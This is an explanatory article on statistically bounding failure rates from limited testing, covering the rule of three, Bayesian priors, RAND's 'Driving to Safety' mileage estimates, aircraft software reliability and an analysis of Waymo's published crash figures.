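# Bounding an AI system's failure rate with simulation and limited field trials

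## What does it mean to bound a failure rate?

A system's failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per unit of use, such as deaths per mile for a fleet of cars or harmful replies per conversation for a chatbot. An assessor can't observe this rate directly, so they count the failures in a limited amount of use and work out how high the rate could still be. That upper limit is a bound on the failure rate. Surgeons use such bounds for the risks of an operation, and nuclear engineers for the systems that protect a reactor.

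Bounds of this kind matter more when a system depends on machine learning, because engineers have few ways to prove that a trained model is correct. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argued that this makes evidence from actual use more important, using self-driving cars as their example. But serious failures of a good system are rare, so a trial of practical length will usually contain none. The assessor then has to draw a conclusion from a long period of operation without a serious failure.

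### Failures, exposure and the mix of situations

A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results for language models under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, a wider one adds replies in which the model failed to refuse, and the widest also adds gibberish. Among the models tested, GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time and Gemma almost never did, so moving to the widest definition raises GPT-OSS's failure rate much more than Gemma's.

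Exposure is the amount of use over which an assessor counts failures, measured in miles, trips, conversations or tasks. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) gives a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers in 2013, based on 32,719 deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles. For a chatbot, the unit may be the message. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of an unwanted behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 messages. Multiplying the rate by the exposure gives the expected number of failures, so a service that sends 50 million messages a day should expect about 5,000 of them to show that behaviour.

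A failure rate depends on the unit used. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a customer may need several messages to settle one billing dispute. The failure rate per message then differs from the failure rate per dispute.

The operational distribution is how often each kind of situation arises in real use. (Software engineers usually say "operational profile".) If situation $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of use and the system fails in it at rate $p_i$, the overall failure rate is

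$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i .$$

Suppose a car crashes once per million miles in town and once per ten million miles on the motorway. With the same software, its overall rate is 0.55 crashes per million miles if its owner splits the miles evenly between the two, but 0.19 if 90% of the miles are on motorways.

A chatbot's failure rate also depends on the mix of questions it gets. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine questions in ten resemble the easier set and the rest resemble the harder one, the model would get about 13% wrong. With those proportions reversed, it would get about 41% wrong. So a trial bounds the failure rate in real use only if its situations occur in roughly the same proportions as in real use, or if the assessor reweights the results to match.

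A list of known faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. In a classic study of large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Testers who hunt for faults deliberately pick hard cases, so they may find many faults without learning how often users will meet one.

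### The constant-rate model

To get from a count of failures to a bound, an assessor needs a model of how failures arise. The usual one makes two assumptions. The first is independence: a failure in one mile or message makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The second is that the rate stays the same throughout. If both hold, and $p$ is the failure rate and $n$ the exposure, then the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events:

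$$P(k \text{ failures}) = \frac{(pn)^k}{k!}\, e^{-pn} .$$

The average of this distribution is $pn$, the rate times the exposure. For separate trials that each either fail or succeed, the exact chance of no failures is $(1-p)^n$, which is nearly equal to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small.

Geiger counters fit the assumptions well, but cars and chatbots less so, because neighbouring miles share a road and the weather, and each message in a conversation depends on the ones before it. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent responses can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones. For example, suppose a tester collects 3,000 clean messages from 30 conversations of 100 messages each, and that if one message in a conversation fails, they all do. The 3,000 messages then amount to only 30 independent trials.

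The second assumption fails whenever a company updates the software or users change their habits. NIST, the US standards institute, partly addresses this in its statistics handbook by treating a changing rate as a series of constant ones, week by week or month by month. If failures stay independent while the rate changes, a trial with no failures still bounds the average rate over the trial. It doesn't bound next month's rate unless the assessor has reason to think next month will be like the last.

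Zhao and colleagues, like most of the literature on self-driving cars, still use the constant-rate model. They consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. That seems reasonable as long as one remembers that the usual violations of the model's assumptions, especially clustered failures, make the computed bound tighter than it should be.

### Three thousand clean trials

Setting $k = 0$ in the Poisson formula leaves $e^{-pn}$, the chance of seeing no failures at all in $n$ units of use. An assessor who wants 95% confidence asks which rate would make a clean run a 5% event:

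$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad pn = \ln 20 \approx 3.00 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p} .$$

A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and a higher failure rate makes a clean run less likely. So 3,000 clean trials support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A claim of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean trials. At 99% confidence, the 1 in 1,000 claim takes about 4,600 clean trials. If the system fails once during testing, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to support that claim at 95% confidence.

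Doctors know this as the rule of three. They usually state it the other way round, saying that after $n$ patients without a complication, the risk could still be as high as $3/n$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to fellow surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

The amount of failure-free testing the rule requires depends on the target failure rate. Zhao sketches a claim that fewer than 2.5% of a customer-support chatbot's billing conversations contain a serious failure. Supporting that claim would take about 120 independent conversations with no serious failure. For a target equal to the death rate of human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 275 million miles without a death.

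A clean record does not show that the failure rate is zero, because many rates above zero produce clean records most of the time:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 1,000 trials | Chance of no failures in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 97% |

A thousand trials without a failure all but rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but they can't reliably distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, because at either rate a thousand trials would usually produce no failures. OpenAI says of its own tests that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million. The formula puts the chance of missing it at 90%. A test with no recorded failures also covers only the kinds of failure that testers were looking for. *Controlling the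 Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this by bounding the chance that the next output contains a failure unlike any seen before.

A medical case shows what goes wrong when people treat zero observed failures as a zero failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a blood test for rare metabolic disorders that had given correct negative results for about 13,000 newborns. Then Smith's daughter tested positive for a disorder that affects one child in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate were zero, she would certainly have had the disorder. Using the rule-of-three upper limit of 3 in 13,000 as the false-positive rate lowers the probability to 1.8%. The three statisticians' best estimate, which also drew on expert opinion about the test, was 5.3%. The upper limit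 was a poor substitute for the rate here, and overestimating the rate was not cautious, because it made the child's illness seem less likely.

### Confidence bounds and credible bounds

The $3/n$ limit is a 95% confidence bound. The 95% describes the rule used to calculate the limit, which gives a true limit in 95% of repeated trials. If the system's failure rate were higher than this limit, the system would get through the trial without a failure at most 5% of the time.

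Most people want to know how probable it is that this particular system, having passed, is better than the limit. A confidence bound cannot supply that probability. Suppose a regulator certifies a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 clean trials, and a company submits 1,000 systems that each have a failure rate of 1 in 900. About 36 of them will pass by luck, and all 36 certificates will be false because no system in the batch meets the limit. The regulator's rule still worked as advertised, since it turned away more than 95% of the bad systems.

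People often confuse the two questions. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and professional statisticians, and found that many participants read a confidence interval as a range that probably contains the true value.

A credible bound does answer the second question. Given a prior and the data, the failure rate has, say, a 95% probability of lying below the bound. The prior is the assessor's probability distribution over possible failure rates before the trial. Greenland and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the prior is an extra assumption. It is added to everything the confidence bound already assumes.

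### Updating a prior on clean trials

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data. For each candidate failure rate, the assessor multiplies its prior probability by its likelihood, which is the chance of the observed result if that rate were true. The assessor then rescales the products to add up to one. The rescaled values are the posterior, the assessor's probabilities after the trial.

Suppose a system's failure rate must be either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the assessor thinks the two are equally likely. The system then completes 1,000 trials without a failure.

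| Candidate rate | Prior | Likelihood of 1,000 clean trials | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | $e^{-1}$ = 0.368 | 0.184 | 27% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | $e^{-0.01}$ = 0.990 | 0.495 | 73% |

The clean run is about 2.7 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one (0.990 against 0.368). An assessor who considered the two rates equally likely before the trial would now give the lower one a probability of 73%. One who started at 10% would end at only 23%, and one who started at 99% would end just above 99.6%.

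If the run continues to 3,000 clean trials, again from even odds, the probability of the lower rate rises to just over 95%, so the 95% credible bound drops to 1 in 100,000. The confidence bound from the same 3,000 trials is 1 in 1,000. The hundredfold difference comes from the prior, which assigned zero probability to every rate between the two candidates.

Real priors spread their probability over a continuous range of rates (gamma distributions are a common choice), but they affect the result just as much. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent (a substance that radiologists inject to make scans readable) that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. A flat prior, which treats all possible risks as equally probable, gives almost exactly the same limit. When they instead used a prior based on the old agent,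 which caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients, the limit fell to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the earlier figure.

By their estimate, that prior was worth only 28 patients' evidence. It could still move the limit so far because it put most of its weight on risks very close to zero, which a trial without failures can never count against. Enough failure-free data will correct a prior that is too pessimistic, but only a failure can start to correct one that is too optimistic. An optimistic prior therefore needs good evidence from outside the trial.

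Real trials are much scarcer than simulated ones. By 2020, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million automated miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues. It is unclear how much evidence the simulated miles provide about failures on real roads.

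## How many miles would it take to show that a self-driving car is safe?

Between 2009 and 2015, Google's self-driving cars covered about 1.3 million miles in automated mode and had 11 crashes, of which two caused injuries and none caused deaths. Researchers at Virginia Tech compared this record with that of human drivers and found signs that Google's cars had fewer crashes that only damaged property, but the cars had driven too few miles for them to conclude anything about injuries or deaths. Kalra and Paddock, then at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how many miles would be enough.

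RAND's 2016 report *Driving to Safety* calculates how many miles a car must be driven to meet each of three goals: showing that it fails no more often than human drivers do, estimating its failure rate to within 20%, and showing that it fails 20% less often than human drivers do. It does so separately for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes, using American figures for 2013 as the human benchmark. All the results below use 95% confidence.

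| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

To turn miles into years, they imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. That fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year.

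### A run with no deaths

For a clean run, Kalra and Paddock use the exact form of the rule of three. If $R$ is the chance that a car gets through a mile without a failure, the distance needed for confidence $C$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} .$$

At the death rate for human drivers, $R$ is $1 - 1.09\times10^{-8}$. With $C = 0.95$, the formula gives 275 million miles, which the imagined fleet would take 12.5 years to drive.

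The required distance depends on the confidence level, and at 99% it is 422 million miles. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to 64 million miles, but then a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass half the time. ISO 21448, an international standard for assisted and automated driving, now includes the formula. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard uses it to set how far a car must drive without a hazardous event before road testing can stop.

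Kalra and Paddock treat the 275 million miles as a minimum, since real cars will sometimes kill people. A car that kills 20% fewer people than human drivers has only a 9% chance of driving that far without a death, and a car that kills half as many has a 22% chance. Most cars that are moderately better than human drivers would therefore fail a test that allowed no deaths over that distance.

A tester can't turn a failed test into a pass by driving further. If the tester had decided at the outset to allow one death, 435 million miles would have given 95% confidence. But extending a failed test to 435 million miles gives a car exactly as deadly as human drivers a second chance to pass. Such a car passes the original test 5% of the time and the extended one a further 2.6% of the time, so the rate of false passes rises to 7.6%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual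 risk* rules out such extensions for this reason. The tester has to start again, and may have to modify the car first.

### Measuring the death rate

A bound leaves open how far below it the true rate lies. To estimate the rate itself, one divides the number of deaths $x$ by the miles driven $n$. If $x$ is large, its random variation roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{x}$. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is then

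$$\frac{x \pm 1.96\sqrt{x}}{n} ,$$

and the margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. For a margin of 20%, $x$ has to be $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or about 96 deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would take 8.8 billion miles to cause that many, which is 400 years of driving for 100 cars.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of deaths needed, to 384, and the distance, to 35 billion miles. The number of deaths needed doesn't depend on how safe the car is, so a safer car has to drive further to reach it. At the original margin, a car with half the human death rate would have to drive 17.6 billion miles instead of 8.8 billion.

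### Showing an improvement over human drivers

Regulators may care less about the exact rate than about whether the car beats human drivers. For this, Kalra and Paddock use a significance test. The tester assumes that the car's death rate is at least the human rate $H$ and gives up the assumption only if the upper confidence bound falls below $H$:

$$\frac{x + 1.645\sqrt{x}}{n} < H .$$

(The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only the upper limit matters here.) If the car's true death rate is $\lambda$, it should cause about $\lambda n$ deaths. Putting that in for $x$ and solving for the distance gives

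$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645}{H-\lambda}\right)^2 .$$

For a car that is 20% safer, $\lambda$ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and $n$ is about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is 43 for the car and 54 for human drivers.

This assumes that the car causes exactly the expected number of deaths. In a real trial the count will be too high about half the time, and the car will then fail the test even though it is safer. Statisticians call the chance that a test detects a real improvement its power, so 5 billion miles give a power of 50%. To raise it to 80%, one adds 0.842 to the multiplier:

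$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{H-\lambda}\right)^2 \approx 11.3 \text{ billion miles}.$$

The imagined fleet would take 518 years to drive that far, with 99 expected deaths. If the car were only 5% safer, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles.

Detecting a difference between two failure rates generally takes far more data than bounding one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about safety tests for language models. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, has only a 22.6% chance of showing that a new model halves a 1% harm rate. But if a model gave no harmful replies to those prompts, the rule of three would put its harm rate below about 0.6%, provided the prompts were independent and represented the use in question.

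### Checking the formula with an exact test

The normal distribution approximates the Poisson distribution poorly when the expected count is small. Kalra and Paddock say the approximation needs more than 30 expected failures. Their example of a car that is 20% safer than human drivers easily meets this condition, and the error is modest, since an exact test needs about 13 billion miles instead of 11 billion. But they also plot the formula for cars up to 90% safer. The expected number of deaths drops below 30 once the improvement exceeds about 31%, so the formula is unreliable over most of the graph.

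Take a car that is 80% safer, with 0.218 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula gives

$$n = 0.218\times10^{-8}\left(\frac{2.487}{0.872\times10^{-8}}\right)^2 \approx 177 \text{ million miles}.$$

A total of 177 million miles can't be enough, because even a car that causes no deaths must drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. In 177 million miles, a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would cause 1.9 deaths on average and have a 14% chance of causing none.

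An exact test avoids the bell curve. The tester decides in advance on the largest number of deaths $c$ that the car may cause and still pass. The distance $n$ then has to satisfy two conditions, both of which come straight from the Poisson formula:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{c} \frac{(Hn)^k}{k!}e^{-Hn} \le 0.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{c} \frac{(\lambda n)^k}{k!}e^{-\lambda n} \ge 0.80 .$$

The first condition keeps a car with the human death rate from passing more than 5% of the time. The second gives the safer car at least an 80% chance of passing. Working upwards from $c = 0$:

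| Deaths allowed | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a car 80% safer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 87% |

With two deaths allowed, the first condition requires $Hn$ to be at least 6.30, so the test must cover at least 578 million miles. Over that distance, the safer car should cause 1.26 deaths on average, and it has an 87% chance of causing no more than two. This is the shortest test that meets both conditions, and it is more than three times as long as the formula gives.

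*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) also uses an exact test for fatal accidents, and notes that Kalra and Paddock used an estimated Poisson rate instead. The exact test strengthens Kalra and Paddock's argument, because their approximation understates how hard it is to show that a car is safe.

### Injuries and crashes

The argument is much weaker for injuries and crashes. Showing that a fleet meets the human benchmark for reported crashes would take 1.6 million miles without a crash, and Google's fleet had already driven 1.3 million. But it had been in 11 crashes by then, so a crash-free record was no longer possible, although seven of them were too minor for the state to require a report.

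A test that allows some failures is still practical if the car is much better than human drivers. By the exact method, a car with 80% fewer injuries needs about 8.2 million miles to show an improvement with 80% power, which would take the fleet of 100 cars four and a half months. A car that halves injuries needs about 25 million miles, or 14 months. The distance becomes impractical when the improvement is small, reaching 161 million miles for a 20% reduction. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge this in their discussion, but in their key findings they say that test-driving alone cannot settle the question for deaths or injuries, which seems too strong for injuries.

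In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested judging self-driving cars by their crashes rather than by deaths. Seat belts and air bags keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and they will still be there when the car drives itself. Reading from RAND's graph, he estimated that this would take about 1 million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

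The proposal is reasonable if the aim is to reduce crashes. But a death rate is the crash rate multiplied by the average number of deaths per crash, and a self-driving car may crash in different ways than a human driver does. If it had half as many crashes and each was three times as deadly, it would kill 50% more people. Seat belts also don't protect a pedestrian the car fails to detect.

Measuring deaths per crash separately doesn't reduce the driving needed. Human drivers cause about one death per 174 reported crashes, so a car that crashes half as often could cause up to one death per 87 crashes without exceeding their death rate per mile. By the rule of three, showing that the car stays within that limit takes about 261 crashes without a death, and at half the human crash rate, the car would have to drive 275 million miles to have that many crashes. Counting crashes shortens the test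 only if evidence about their severity comes from another source, such as the speed of impact and what doctors know about injuries at that speed.

*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) shows the same difficulty by comparing the rates of different hazardous events. Human test drivers take over from a self-driving car about 100,000 times as often as a fatal accident occurs, so millions of test miles provide plenty of data on takeovers but very little on deaths.

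### The human benchmark

Thomas (2016), replying to Bishop in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the test cars would have to face the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often. The national average covers drunk drivers, old cars and icy roads. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls it unfair to compare this average with a new robotaxi driving slowly on good roads in good weather. Leaving out motorcycles also lowers the human benchmark and lengthens the test, because their riders die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile.

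Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as a known constant, which they admit is generous. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got better. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that it rose from 1.11 to 1.37 during the pandemic, when people drove less but more dangerously, and by 2024 it was back down to 1.20. Whether a self-driving car passes could therefore depend on the year used as the benchmark, since it would need 275 million miles without a death against a rate of 1.09 but only 219 million against 1.37.

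People also don't report all injuries and crashes. Adjusting for this raises the human benchmark to about 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. If a company records all its cars' crashes, even minor ones, a comparison with the unadjusted figures makes the cars look worse than they are.

In the journal version of their paper, Kalra and Paddock also point out that developers will keep improving the software during a test that lasts years. The changes may make the car safer, but the early miles will have tested an older version of the software, so even more driving may be necessary.

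### The same problem in aircraft software

Software engineers had faced this problem more than twenty years earlier, as Zhao and colleagues note. The most quoted safety requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defended the figure as sensible because it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. But they argued that nobody could show before the aircraft flew that complex software met the requirement.

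Their reasoning was Bayesian. Suppose an assessor starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, which they represent with a flat prior, and the software then runs for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t} .$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives a probability of one half, so an assessor who has seen a system run for $t_0$ hours without failure can give only even odds that it will run for another $t_0$ hours without failure. To give even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the assessor would first have to see a billion, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

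A strong prior reduces the testing needed, but most of the confidence then has to come from the prior. In one example, the software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the assessor wants a 50% chance that it will run for a million more. Under one prior that gives this result, the chance of a million hours without failure was already 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

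At NASA, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. Someone testing a single copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a failure. Testing 10,000 copies would shorten the wait to 114 years, but they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

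They also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will almost never fail together. But if joint failures happen once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show none, so the engineers will continue to assume independence. In an earlier experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

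Human drivers are a less demanding benchmark than the airliner requirement. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours, which is about 270 times the rate the airliner requirement allows. A large commercial fleet could drive enough miles to test a claim at that level, but a test fleet could not.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that what testing can establish depends on how much testing someone can do and on what else they know about the system. It rejects the common reading of the 1993 argument as a fixed limit. With 90% prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, for instance, Zhao and colleagues require 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million. Faster computers had also made very long simulated tests practical by 2011, but Littlewood and Strigini warned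 that such tests raise doubts about the test equipment and about whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure.

### What Kalra and Paddock concluded

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety." They meant that test driving alone cannot establish the cars' safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they go on sale. They thought this might be impossible even with other methods. They did not find that the cars are dangerous or that road data can never settle the question.

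The remedies they list include simulation, mathematical modelling, tests of how the car behaves in chosen scenarios, focused testing of hardware and software, and accelerated testing, which puts a system under more stress than normal use does. They don't estimate how many road miles any of these could replace. They also mention that a shorter test could suffice if regulators only required the cars to be no more than slightly worse than human drivers, and the cars were in fact better.

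Because some uncertainty will remain at release, they recommend pilot studies as a step between testing and widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also want regulators to collect data from the pilots, review it on a set schedule and change the safety requirements accordingly.

Grazebrook (2016), an engineer writing from Airbus in the mailing list discussion of the RAND report, went further. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, he asked why anyone should spend money on road testing at all, arguing that a realistic road test puts the public at just as much risk as a gradual, well-monitored release. This seems somewhat overstated, since test cars usually carry a trained driver who can take over. But miles do accumulate much faster after release. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in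 about six and a half weeks.

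## What have the miles driven since 2016 shown?

Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is just under Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles. Waymo compares its number of crashes, whoever caused them, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

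| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. With three serious crashes observed, the exact Poisson method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the expected number of such crashes. Even the upper limit is 85% below the benchmark.

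Waymo's injury crashes also seem to be milder. About 1.6% of them caused a serious injury or a death, compared with 5.7% in the human benchmark. This eases the worry that self-driving cars might have fewer but deadlier crashes.

### Deaths

Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its result on serious injuries can still be strong, because fatal crashes are much rarer than serious ones, even among human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four of Waymo's areas. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, compared with 58 serious ones.

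Driverless Waymo cars have been in at least three fatal crashes:

- In January 2025, an SUV hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco at high speed, killing one person. One of the waiting cars was an empty Waymo, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*.
- In September 2025, a Waymo was turning into a parking lot when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. The impact sent the rider into another car's path, and the rider died in hospital, as Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) recounts.
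- In August 2026, another vehicle struck a pedestrian in Dallas and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo. Police said nobody was at fault, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

The Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five areas in Waymo's figures, which leaves two fatal crashes to compare with the expected six. If Waymo's cars were as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, they would still have a 6% chance of two or fewer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21% more.

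The 95% fall in serious crashes does not show that deaths have fallen by as much. Waymo's three serious crashes presumably include the two fatal ones, whereas only about one in ten serious crashes in the human figures was fatal. Three crashes are too few to tell whether that difference is due to chance.

### Why 271 million miles can't be compared with 275 million

Waymo has driven 4 million fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's threshold, which applies only if there are no deaths. Driving the remaining miles would not meet it, because Waymo's first fatal crash came after about 50 million rider-only miles. A test designed from the outset to allow two deaths would require 578 million miles.

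The two figures also measure different things. Kalra and Paddock used deaths per mile, while Waymo counts how many of its own vehicles are in crashes. Suppose two cars drive 100 miles each and then collide, killing one person. That is one death in 200 miles of driving, but each car had one fatal crash in 100 miles. Comparing that crash rate with the general death rate would make a fleet of such cars look twice as deadly as it is. Police-reported crashes in America involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so the error is usually large.

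The benchmark also depends on where the miles are driven. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is a national average that includes freeways and country roads. The IIHS data, which cover city and suburban streets in Waymo's areas, give 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Demonstrating a rate below that benchmark would take only 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo passed that distance in late 2025, but by then its vehicles had been involved in at least one fatal crash.

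With the same benchmark, if Waymo's cars have 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, an exact test would need about 290 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement. If they have 50% fewer, it would need about 880 million miles, which Waymo would reach in roughly three more years at its present pace. If the improvement is large, a useful result on deaths would therefore take far fewer miles than the billions in RAND's report.

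### The IIHS study

Waymo's own researchers developed the methods behind its figures, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh and colleagues started from the crash reports that American regulators require of companies running automated cars. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded incidents off public roads or under manual driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside entering a car park. That left 736 crashes.

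The three researchers then read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million rider-only miles in that period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

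The result depends heavily on the judgement about what people would report. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 39 were "maybe" cases, and without them the reduction would have been 88%. But if the researchers had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample, however minor, Waymo's rate would have been almost twice the human rate.

As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them for 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. That seems doubtful, because the percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they counted. Still, raising Waymo's rate in that proportion would only lower the reduction from 68% to about 64%.

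Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, its crash rate was 3% higher, but this was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

### How the choice of benchmark changes the result

Commentators disagree about how much this proves. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argued that the question was still open. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* took the opposite view, but it quoted the journalist Timothy Lee as saying that outsiders should ideally do more of the analysis. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing crashes by miles is not enough, because the comparison also depends on the benchmark, the area and the driving conditions.

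Underreporting is the easiest of these problems to quantify. By a federal estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own. Waymo therefore raises the human rate, which changes its reduction in injury crashes from 74% to 82%. It doesn't adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons than they are.

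Location has a bigger effect. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used the human crash rate of the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mostly in the city. Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars drive, which raises the rate because dense districts have more crashes. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.3. The adjustment for underreporting accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, so much of the remaining gap presumably comes from location.

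Waymo's approach seems better in principle, but its result depends heavily on the company's modelling. One can test how heavily by making the comparison deliberately unfavourable to Waymo. Across all its areas, Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, including minor ones that nobody would have reported to the police. The IIHS rate for human drivers is 1.49, with no adjustment for underreporting or for Waymo's choice of streets, so Waymo's rate is still 55% lower.

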